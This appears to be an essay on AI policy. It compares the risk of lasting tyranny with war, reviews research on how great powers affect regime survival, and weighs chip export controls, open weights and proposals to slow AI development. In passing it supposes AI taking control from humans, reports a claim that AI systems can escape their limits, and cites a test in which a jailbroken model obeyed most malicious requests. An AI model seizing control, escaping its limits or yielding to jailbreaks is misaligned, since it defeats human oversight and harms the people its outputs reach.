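If a tyranny could last for a million years, preventing it might matter more than preventing almost any war that people could recover from. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of losing a war that would do as much harm as 50 years of tyranny. The expected harm is five years of tyranny. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million-year tyranny has an expected harm of 1,000 years of tyranny, or 200 times as much. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

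This argument still works if overthrowing the tyranny is possible but very unlikely. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that humanity would still have lost most of what it could expect from the future in that case.

But the result depends heavily on how long the regime lasts. With a yearly collapse risk of 0.07 percent, low enough for an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the average tyranny would last about 1,400 years. The expected harm would be 1.4 years of tyranny, less than the expected harm of the war. So the ranking depends on whether the collapse risk can fall far below anything in the historical record, which is the part of the argument with the least evidence.

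A large harm is also a reason to act only if people can do something about it. Many critics think the effects of present actions will fade over long periods, except for those of human extinction. MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it seems, since another species might eventually build a civilisation in our place. He adds that AI which took control from humans would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who wants to prevent that for the sake of the distant future is already judging one civilisation better than another, and needs a reason not to make similar judgments about American and Chinese dominance. This is a good reply to people who make extinction the only exception, but it doesn't help anyone work out which policy would lead to the better future.

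The comparison also treats the war and the tyranny as separate events. If defeat could bring a regime that nobody could remove, a long future would also be a reason to favour military strength. A war that killed everyone would also be irreversible.

People who fear a permanent disaster can come to accept permanent remedies. Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the reason for creating a world government, which might then turn totalitarian with no free countries left to challenge it. By his estimates, totalitarianism is 250 times more likely under a single world government than in a world that keeps its independent countries.

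## Does the balance of power decide which regimes survive?

Political scientists who have studied two centuries of wars, revolutions and invasions find that powerful states affect which regimes survive, but that armies have been better at keeping dictatorships in place than at creating democracies. This matters because if the strongest state always spread its own form of government, a free country that lost the military contest would lose its freedom too, and there would be little point in asking whether political regime or military advantage matters more.

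### Waves of regime change

Democracies multiplied in the early 1920s, the late 1940s and the 1990s, each time after one great power had won and a rival had lost or collapsed. Gunitsky (2014), in *From Shocks to Waves*, argues that sudden shifts of power among the leading states caused these waves, and also helped fascism and communism to spread. Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*, discuss his later book, *Aftershocks*, which describes three ways this happens. A rising power can coerce other countries, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe after 1945, or offer them inducements, as the United States did with Marshall Plan aid. Other countries may also copy a rising power because it seems to be succeeding. Many admired Nazi Germany in the 1930s because its economy had recovered while democracies were still in the Depression.

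Gunitsky tested the theory on about 7,000 yearly observations of countries between 1900 and 2000. He measured power mainly with an index of national capabilities, and democracy with a score from −10 to 10. *Robustness Checks*, an appendix to the 2014 article, contains enough detail to calculate the size of the effect. When the American share of the leading states' power grew by two percentage points a year for five years, the average country's democracy score was about 0.23 points higher than otherwise. The same growth in the Soviet share went with a score about 0.47 points lower. The estimate for Nazi Germany is larger but less reliable, since it comes from only 521 observations and is not statistically significant when calculated from one-year changes.

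These effects are small compared with the more than 15 points a country gains when it goes from harsh dictatorship to full democracy. But they probably understate the influence of the great powers, because the calculation also adjusts for how many other countries are democratic, which removes some of the effect of a wave that spreads from one country to the next.

The end of the Cold War fits the theory less well than the world wars do. On the index of capabilities, the Soviet Union was still ahead of the United States in the mid-1980s. It lost most of its power between 1990 and 1992, after it had let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. Kyle Lascurettes, one of the book's reviewers, points out that the change of regimes came before the main loss of power and partly caused it. Gunitsky accepts that Soviet reforms caused the shock, but replies that the shock still set off changes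 in other countries. If the reforms did cause it, one of the century's largest shifts of power began with politics inside a regime rather than a defeat in war.

Some democratic waves also begin without a shift in power among the great powers. In *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective*, Gunitsky counts 13 waves over more than two centuries and traces some to links between countries instead.

Democratic waves tend to recede. After the First World War, almost all of Europe's new states adopted parliaments and universal suffrage, but most of these democracies failed within 20 years. Seva Gunitsky's *Aftershocks* (2017) calls this "democratic overstretch". A shock pushes countries to adopt democracy before they have the institutions to sustain it, and they fall back when the outside pressure fades. The fascist and communist waves ended differently. Foreign armies destroyed the fascist regimes,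 and Soviet force kept the communist ones in power until Moscow stopped using it.

### What the leading powers want

A powerful state does not always want other countries to share its form of government. Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, studied sovereign countries from 1820 to 2000 and found that they tended to become more democratic as they grew richer. How much more depended on which powers dominated the world and whether they had rivals. The figures below come from Boix's estimates, on a democracy score that runs from 0 to 1:

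| International order | Years | Change in democracy score when a country's income doubles |
|---|---|---|
| All great powers are democracies | 1918–32, 1991–2000 | +0.12 |
| Democratic and autocratic blocs compete | 1933–90 | +0.07 |
| Alliances mix democracies and autocracies | 1848–1917 | +0.06 |
| Autocracies dominate | 1800–48 | −0.02 |

An autocratic power without serious rivals has two reasons to suppress democracy abroad. Voters in a client state might elect a government that breaks the alliance, and a free neighbour can shelter the autocrat's own opponents. After Napoleon's defeat, the monarchies of the Holy Alliance crushed liberal uprisings in Naples, Piedmont, Spain, Poland and Hungary.

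Boix expects a democratic power without rivals to support democracy in most places, because it loses little if a new democracy collapses. When it has a rival, a collapse might bring a hostile revolutionary government to power, so it often prefers a friendly dictator in poor countries. In South Korea, for example, the United States supported the dictatorship in 1979–80 because it feared another revolution like Iran's, but strongly supported the transition to democracy in 1987, when the country was richer. Across all countries, an alliance with the United States made democracies less likely to break down, except during the Cold War.

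Boix has few periods to compare, and autocracies dominated in only one of them, when hardly any country was democratic and income records were poor. The estimates also measure how the great powers changed the effect of economic growth, not how many governments they saved or overthrew. Most regimes lasted through the last three decades of the Cold War. Of the 53 countries that were democracies in 1960, 45 were still democracies in 1990, and of the 70 that were not, 54 were still under authoritarian rule.

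### Overthrowing a government is easier than building one

A strong state can decide another country's regime most directly by removing its government. In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes examined 70 such cases from the twentieth century and found that, on average, the targets became little more democratic than similar countries that nobody had invaded or subverted. *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, a 2012 Belfer Center brief on the same research, reports that democracies were no better than autocracies at producing democratic change, and that the United States was no better than other democracies.

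Removing a leader and leaving the political institutions in place worked worst. American-backed coups in Iran in 1953 and Chile in 1973 led to dictatorships. Interveners did better when they organised elections or built other democratic institutions, but only where a developed economy, few ethnic divisions and earlier experience of representative government already favoured democracy. Japan and West Germany had industrial economies and fairly homogeneous populations in 1945. Iraq had deep sectarian divisions in 2003. After a decade of war that killed about 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians, it was barely more democratic than under Saddam Hussein.

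Weak and poor states are the easiest to defeat and the least likely to become democracies afterwards, so the record may partly reflect which countries interveners chose. Monten and Downes tried to correct for this by comparing each target with similar countries. Efforts to build democratic institutions still seemed to help, but the result was significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, as Peceny (2014) notes in *Article Review 26*. Peceny adds that the study leaves out peacekeeping missions that ended in democracy, as well as American pressure on allies such as El Salvador, where no foreign power removed the leader. Including those cases might make intervention look better, though including failed attempts, such as American support for rebels in Angola, might make it look worse.

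Overthrowing a foreign government often fails to bring stability or loyalty. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work* reports that more than 40 percent of the countries whose governments are overthrown have a civil war within ten years, although some would probably have had one anyway. Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, found that imposing a new regime on a country damages its relations with the intervening country more often than it improves them.

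Two events in 2026 show how much a far stronger country can do without changing a regime. American forces seized Venezuela's president in January, and the remaining government had little choice but to follow most of Washington's instructions, according to IPS's *Regime Change* (2026), an opinion article from April. American and Israeli strikes, whose stated aims included regime change, killed Iran's supreme leader on 28 February (RNZ, 2026). By 9 March, people were rallying in Tehran for his successor, Mojtaba Khamenei. In *When Do Mass Protests Topple Autocrats?*, Carothers and Carrier (2026) warned the next day that recent uprisings in other autocracies gave reason for caution about the hope that protesters would topple the regime.

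### Who leads, and by how much

The closest precedent for an overwhelming American lead in AI is the decade after the Soviet collapse. The share of countries that were democracies stayed between 30 and 40 percent from 1960 to 1990, then rose to almost two thirds by the end of the century. But Washington kept supporting most autocracies in the Middle East, and the Chinese Communist Party stayed in power. On this record, an overwhelming lead would do most for democracy in middle-income countries that depend on the United States. It would do little for people in China unless Washington tried to overthrow the Party. China is richer and more homogeneous than Iraq was, but it has nuclear weapons and little experience of democratic government.

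If the American lead were narrow, the Cold War would be a better guide. Most established democracies would probably survive, but the United States would have reasons to court autocrats who could supply minerals, energy or sites for data centres, and to say less about how they treated their citizens. This could strengthen dictatorships, even if the stated aim were to protect the free world.

Existing democracies would be in the most danger if an autocracy held an overwhelming lead, and in that case the two concerns can hardly be separated. The Soviet Union kept communism in power in Eastern Europe for 40 years without having to make it popular. It needed only obedient local governments and an army that could rescue them. However, the Soviet and Holy Alliance examples cover only parts of the world, and both systems had limits. British intervention protected newly independent Belgium in the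 1830s, and revolutions broke out across Europe in 1848. Democrats have a strong reason to fear defeat by an autocracy even if they doubt that their own victory would free anyone else.

A narrow autocratic lead has had much less effect on which regimes survive. Nazi Germany never overtook the United States in power during the 1930s, so fascism gained admirers through its apparent success. The Soviet Union led on the index of capabilities only a few years before it collapsed. In his 2019 reply to reviewers, Gunitsky wrote that China had mostly preferred business partnerships to promoting its regime, but he doubted this would last. China's exports of surveillance technology already help some governments that want to control their citizens. If China led narrowly in AI, more governments might also decide that its political system worked better, particularly if democracies were in crisis at the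 time.

AI could change this pattern by reducing the lives and money that an occupier loses. The United States lost soldiers and, by one estimate, spent more than $4.5 trillion trying to remake Iraq. Machines that could patrol streets and read every message would prevent some of these losses. They would be more useful for propping up a puppet ruler than for founding a democracy, because a democracy still needs election losers to accept the result. In Boix's theory, a ruling group accepts democracy when it expects to lose more from repression than from defeat at the polls. Suppose it would lose 3 units from electoral defeat and 5 from repression. It would then prefer elections. If AI cut the loss from repression to 2, it would prefer dictatorship. Economic growth might then do less to make countries democratic, even in a world led by democracies.

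Gunitsky thinks the United States has helped democracy abroad less by promoting it than by being a successful example for other countries to copy. If people attribute America's success to its AI and chips, they have less reason to copy its elections. The example also becomes less persuasive if American democracy declines. In *Between Two Orders*, Kupchan includes the United States among the once stable democracies that are now backsliding. If an AI-enabled coup succeeded in Washington, the leading power would no longer be a democracy.

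History may also be a poor guide to how long the effects would last. Earlier democratic waves receded when the leading power lost interest or its rivals recovered. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent its rivals from recovering, and it might use loyal AI to keep other governments in place long after its own public had stopped caring about them. Alternatively, a lead might pass from one company to another without other countries noticing, and so set off no wave. David Edelstein, another of the book's reviewers, raises the similar possibility that nuclear weapons have made future shifts of power in general less dramatic.

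### Does the form of government decide who wins?

Regime type may also affect the balance of power, if some forms of government are better at gaining power from AI. In *Why China Will Rule AI*, Gardels (2026), the editor of Noema magazine, argues that open societies are at a disadvantage. By "rule" he means control AI, rather than build the best models. He thinks no American institution has the authority to restrain companies whose systems can already escape their limits. In his account, scientists' warnings have no effect, legislators are slow, and people suspect that executives who ask for regulation want to keep out competitors. In China, he says, the Party can give orders, and its power is "nearly impossible ever to lose".

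Gardels's main evidence is a September article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. Chen begins with threats to political and ideological security, such as deepfakes and AI-generated rumours spread by "hostile forces", then turns to cyberattacks, citing American models such as Claude Mythos, and finally to espionage. His list supports the view that Beijing intends to stop people from using AI against the Party, but most of the dangers on it come from human enemies. A minister can order a company to build an AI that stays under control, but that doesn't give its engineers a way to do it. Many of the best Chinese models are also open-weight, and the Party cannot recall a model once people abroad have copies.

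The US government also has more power over AI companies than Gardels suggests. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon acted quickly and harshly against the company, though it did so to remove limits on the technology's use. The obvious way to fix the weakness Gardels describes is to strengthen the executive, but that is what people who fear an AI-enabled coup most want to avoid.

Democracies' good record in war is more encouraging for open societies, but Stalin's Soviet Union did much of the fighting that defeated Germany. Gunitsky also thinks democracy succeeded partly through luck, because two democratic superpowers rose in places partly protected from their enemies, so geography may explain some of the success that people attribute to elections.

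The evidence on innovation is less direct. American companies lead in AI models, but comparing two countries can't separate the effect of their governments from the effects of wealth, immigration or access to chips. Economic growth is a rough proxy for innovation, since it depends on new technology over the long run. Boix found that a country's level of democracy did not predict its later income. Limits on its rulers' power did, though the result was only weakly significant. Those limits are much of what Gardels sees as the handicap of open societies. If Boix's result holds for AI, a democracy that abandoned those limits to win the race could weaken the economy its military depends on.

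## What each ranking implies for policy, and who supports it

Some policies for competing with China would loosen the limits on a democracy's own rulers, but others would not. Restricting chip exports doesn't weaken American courts or elections, but putting the strongest AI in one secret government project might. People who fear Chinese military power, Chinese authoritarian rule or abuse of power by an American president can therefore often support the same export restrictions, but they disagree much more about who should control AI within the United States.

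The table shows the policy that follows most naturally from each ranking, though people who share a ranking don't always agree on policy.

| Decision | Military advantage first | Autocracy abroad first | Free government at home first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell advanced chips to China | No, because it shortens the American lead | No, because it equips a surveillance state | Usually no, though a longer lead also makes a coup more dangerous |
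| Put AI development under the government | Often yes, for speed and secrecy | Only with strong safeguards | No |
| Release the strongest models' weights | Usually no, because rivals get them too | No, because any police force could use them | Often yes, to spread power |
| Share access to the strongest systems | With close allies, under tight security | With other democracies | With legislatures, courts and independent auditors |
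| Slow development | Only if the lead survives | Only if democracies stay ahead | Yes, to give institutions time |

### Chip exports to China

A spy can steal a model overnight, but chips are physical goods that only a few companies can make. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that chips and chipmaking tools were the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. China can't easily replace the chips it can't buy. An analysis cited by Anthropic and reported by The Decoder puts Huawei's total computing capacity at only 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

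People who put military advantage first and people who fear autocracy abroad both have reason to restrict China's access to chips. The first group wants to limit how many AI systems China can set to work on weapons, and the second wants to limit how many can read citizens' messages. The two groups would restrict different chips, however. Chinese police were already buying facial recognition in 2014, so blocking only the newest chips won't stop ordinary surveillance. Anyone who wants to hinder repression also has reason to restrict older chips and cameras, and to ask whether a buyer supplies the police.

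Current American rules are probably looser than either group would like. Since 15 January 2026, the Commerce Department has considered applications to sell China Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming refusal as it still does for faster chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to show that the sales won't delay American orders and to have an independent American laboratory test the chips. Exporters may ship China at most half as many of each product as they ship to American customers, so China could get up to a third of the combined total. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Nvidia makes much the same argument.

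In November the department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres, which had been a way around the controls. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and it took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is about 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 units per chip. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

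Congress wants to go further. The AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200 (Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 4 December). On 8 December, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reported that the House had added this and two other export-control bills to its annual defence bill. Congress was on track to pass them within days, with support from both parties. Amodei supports all three (Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains in July, when Congress first moved to add them to the defence bill (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

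### One project or several

A single government project could pool the country's chips and keep its methods secret. It would also concentrate power, which Forethought warns could lead to a coup.

The United States may have enough chips that it doesn't need to pool them, even though separate companies waste some by duplicating research. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026, Forethought) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Suppose China has one unit and puts half of it into a single research project. If four American companies each used half a unit for their own research, the United States would still have seven units for everything else, 14 times what China would have left. With Segal's older ratio of five to one, it would have six times as much.

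Secrecy is a better argument for centralising. AI companies can't yet reliably keep foreign spies out, and Parrack thinks they would probably need help to do so. But the government could require better security, and help pay for it, without owning the projects.

Lawmakers are considering a government veto over AI models, which would stop short of ownership. Amodei's November outline would let the government block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were already discussing a veto in September. People who fear loss of control have good reason to want one, but those who fear a coup might worry that a president would use it against a company whose model refused illegal orders. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that worry reasonable.

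Amodei therefore wants officials to follow a clear administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power but thinks officials can't avoid contested judgments, because the science of assessing AI risk is still too weak. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

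The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. People who fear concentrated power have their own reason to agree with him, because a state regulator does not report to the president.

### Open weights and outside access

When a developer releases a model's weights, China gets the model the same day. Anthropic also objects that users can remove the safeguards, according to a summary of its May statement by gu-log (2026). The statement cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 percent of overtly malicious requests after a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. The test shows that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, not that open weights made them weak. But open weights make weak safeguards harder to fix, because a company can't recall a model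 that people have downloaded, as it could repair one it runs itself.

Competition with China can also be a reason for America to release more models. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that one way to win is to own the open model that everyone else builds on. People downloaded China's Qwen three billion times in six months. Downloads overstate the number of users, but countries that build their services on Chinese models may come to depend on China.

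People who put free government first are divided over open models, which reduce citizens' dependence on a few companies but also help the police, who have more computers than citizens do. Meanwhile, the November rule removed a Biden-era American export control on model weights.

A company could let allied governments and a legislature's experts use a model on its own computers without giving them a copy of the weights. Every additional copy is another target for spies. If ten organisations hold copies and each has a 3 percent chance a year of losing its copy, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 26 percent. Remote access avoids much of that risk, but whoever runs the computers can cut off an inconvenient inspector. People who fear a coup would therefore want a law guaranteeing access, and perhaps a second copy under a different authority.

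### How much a lead lets a country slow down

Amodei's September plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democracies would coordinate limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Because Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, that lead limits how much the second step can achieve on its own.

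Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and both countries are advancing at the same speed. If American companies go at half speed while Chinese companies don't slow down, the lead lasts 18 months, by which time American AI is nine months behind its original schedule. If American companies stop completely, the lead lasts nine months, and the delay is also nine months. So however it slows down, a country that does so alone can't delay its AI by more than its lead without falling behind.

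Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make AI safer. But most estimates put the US lead over China at four to nine months, so the US could not delay that long and stay ahead, as he requires, unless its lead grows or China slows down too.

The United States could extend the limit in two ways, but they work against each other. If Chinese developers owe half their progress to copying American models, halving the speed of American progress would slow Chinese progress by a quarter. A nine-month lead would then last three years and allow an 18-month delay. The United States could instead stop the copying, which Chhabra thinks might increase the lead to around 18 months, but then slowing American progress would no longer slow China's.

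Parrack avoids some of this difficulty by treating the advantage in chips as the real lead. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their AI is equally capable. It could then match the Chinese company's speed with about 29 percent of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. This is a good answer to the fear of falling behind, but if China is moving too fast to control its own AI, an American company that matches its speed will have the same problem.

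### The November outline

Amodei's outline for legislation has five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power over the pace of development. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Lifland estimates that this wait would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer than a single wait because each generation of models has to wait before it can help build the next. The estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. If only American companies had to wait, a five-month delay would fit within a nine-month lead but not a four-month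 one.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which Lifland expects would cause delays of about two and four weeks if it continued. Postponing a training run for six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous AI by only two or three days. Slowing AI therefore depends less on when companies train models than on how soon they use them for research.

Amodei opposes a full pause, but Lifland favors one because he thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing, which is close to what Amodei proposes from the start.

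### A gift to China, or to Anthropic?

Chris Brose, president of the weapons company Anduril, argues that America could always catch up with Soviet missiles by building more, whereas a country that falls behind in self-improving AI might never recover. His argument appears in Thiessen (2026), *The AI danger that matters most?*, a column against slowing down. But Amodei already makes it a condition that America not fall behind. A better military objection is that nobody can measure the lead precisely. A government that thinks it has a nine-month lead when it has only four months could slow down too much and learn of its mistake too late.

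Critics also disagree about how much safety rules would weaken America's position. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect that position by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, which is trivial compared with a tenfold advantage in computing power. This estimate may be right for testing and reporting requirements, but it does not cover a waiting period that would shorten America's lead by months when the whole lead is only months long.

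Others doubt Amodei's motives. The Daily Wire accuses Anthropic of using real geopolitical risks to justify rules that would protect its own market position. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the same accusation and also argues that evaluators will depend on AI companies if the companies pay them well, and will soon apply for jobs there if their pay is poor. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron, and points out that bank supervisors have power only because the government requires banks to admit them.

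The November outline partly answers Karpf by making evaluators compulsory, but it leaves open who should pay them. Amodei also opposes letting companies use compliance with AI law as a defence when people sue them, which suggests he isn't interested only in protecting Anthropic. But the company's lobbying has also worried safety advocates, who complained that its draft bill, leaked in October, would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised changes after the complaints (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The November proposals also got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

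In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks the debate over "pacing" AI is confused because nobody has settled what the word means. A limit on research chips, a waiting period and a government veto would all slow AI but give power to different people. Someone who fears losing control of AI might accept whichever delayed it longest, while someone who fears a takeover at home would prefer a fixed waiting period for every company to a veto that an official could use selectively.

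An agreement with China could allow a much longer slowdown, but the talks in 2026 dealt with easier subjects, a hotline for AI incidents and a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither limits how fast either country develops AI. An advocate of military strength would accept limits on development only if inspectors could verify them. Even a treaty that both sides obeyed would do little about China's existing surveillance.

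### What researchers and the public think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The survey asked how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved. Seventy-three percent answered "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people, compared with 86 percent for the spread of false information and 79 percent for the manipulation of public opinion. None of the scenarios was a rival country gaining military superiority, so the survey didn't measure whether researchers would have worried about that more. The survey also predates today's AI agents and this year's wars.

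*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a newer survey on military AI. The polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in January 2026 in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated their support for six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each group, the AI advised a human in one use, acted with human approval in another and acted alone in the third.

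Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the AI became more independent. Weapons that kill without human control were the least popular use in all nine countries, but most people did not reject military AI in general. The best predictor of support was believing that AI is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. People who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that some respondents see military AI as dangerous but necessary, much as Amodei does.

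The unpopularity of autonomous weapons might help people who want to keep a president from commanding a drone army. But the survey measured moral objections to machines making life-and-death decisions, not fear that a ruler would use such weapons against citizens, so voters who oppose these weapons may not have considered the risk of a coup.

Neither survey included a question that had people rank military advantage against free government, so neither shows which ranking has more support. Separate questions about China and surveillance would not show this either, since many people would call both serious. Respondents would have to choose, for example, between a policy that lengthened America's lead over China and one that made it harder for any American president to misuse AI.
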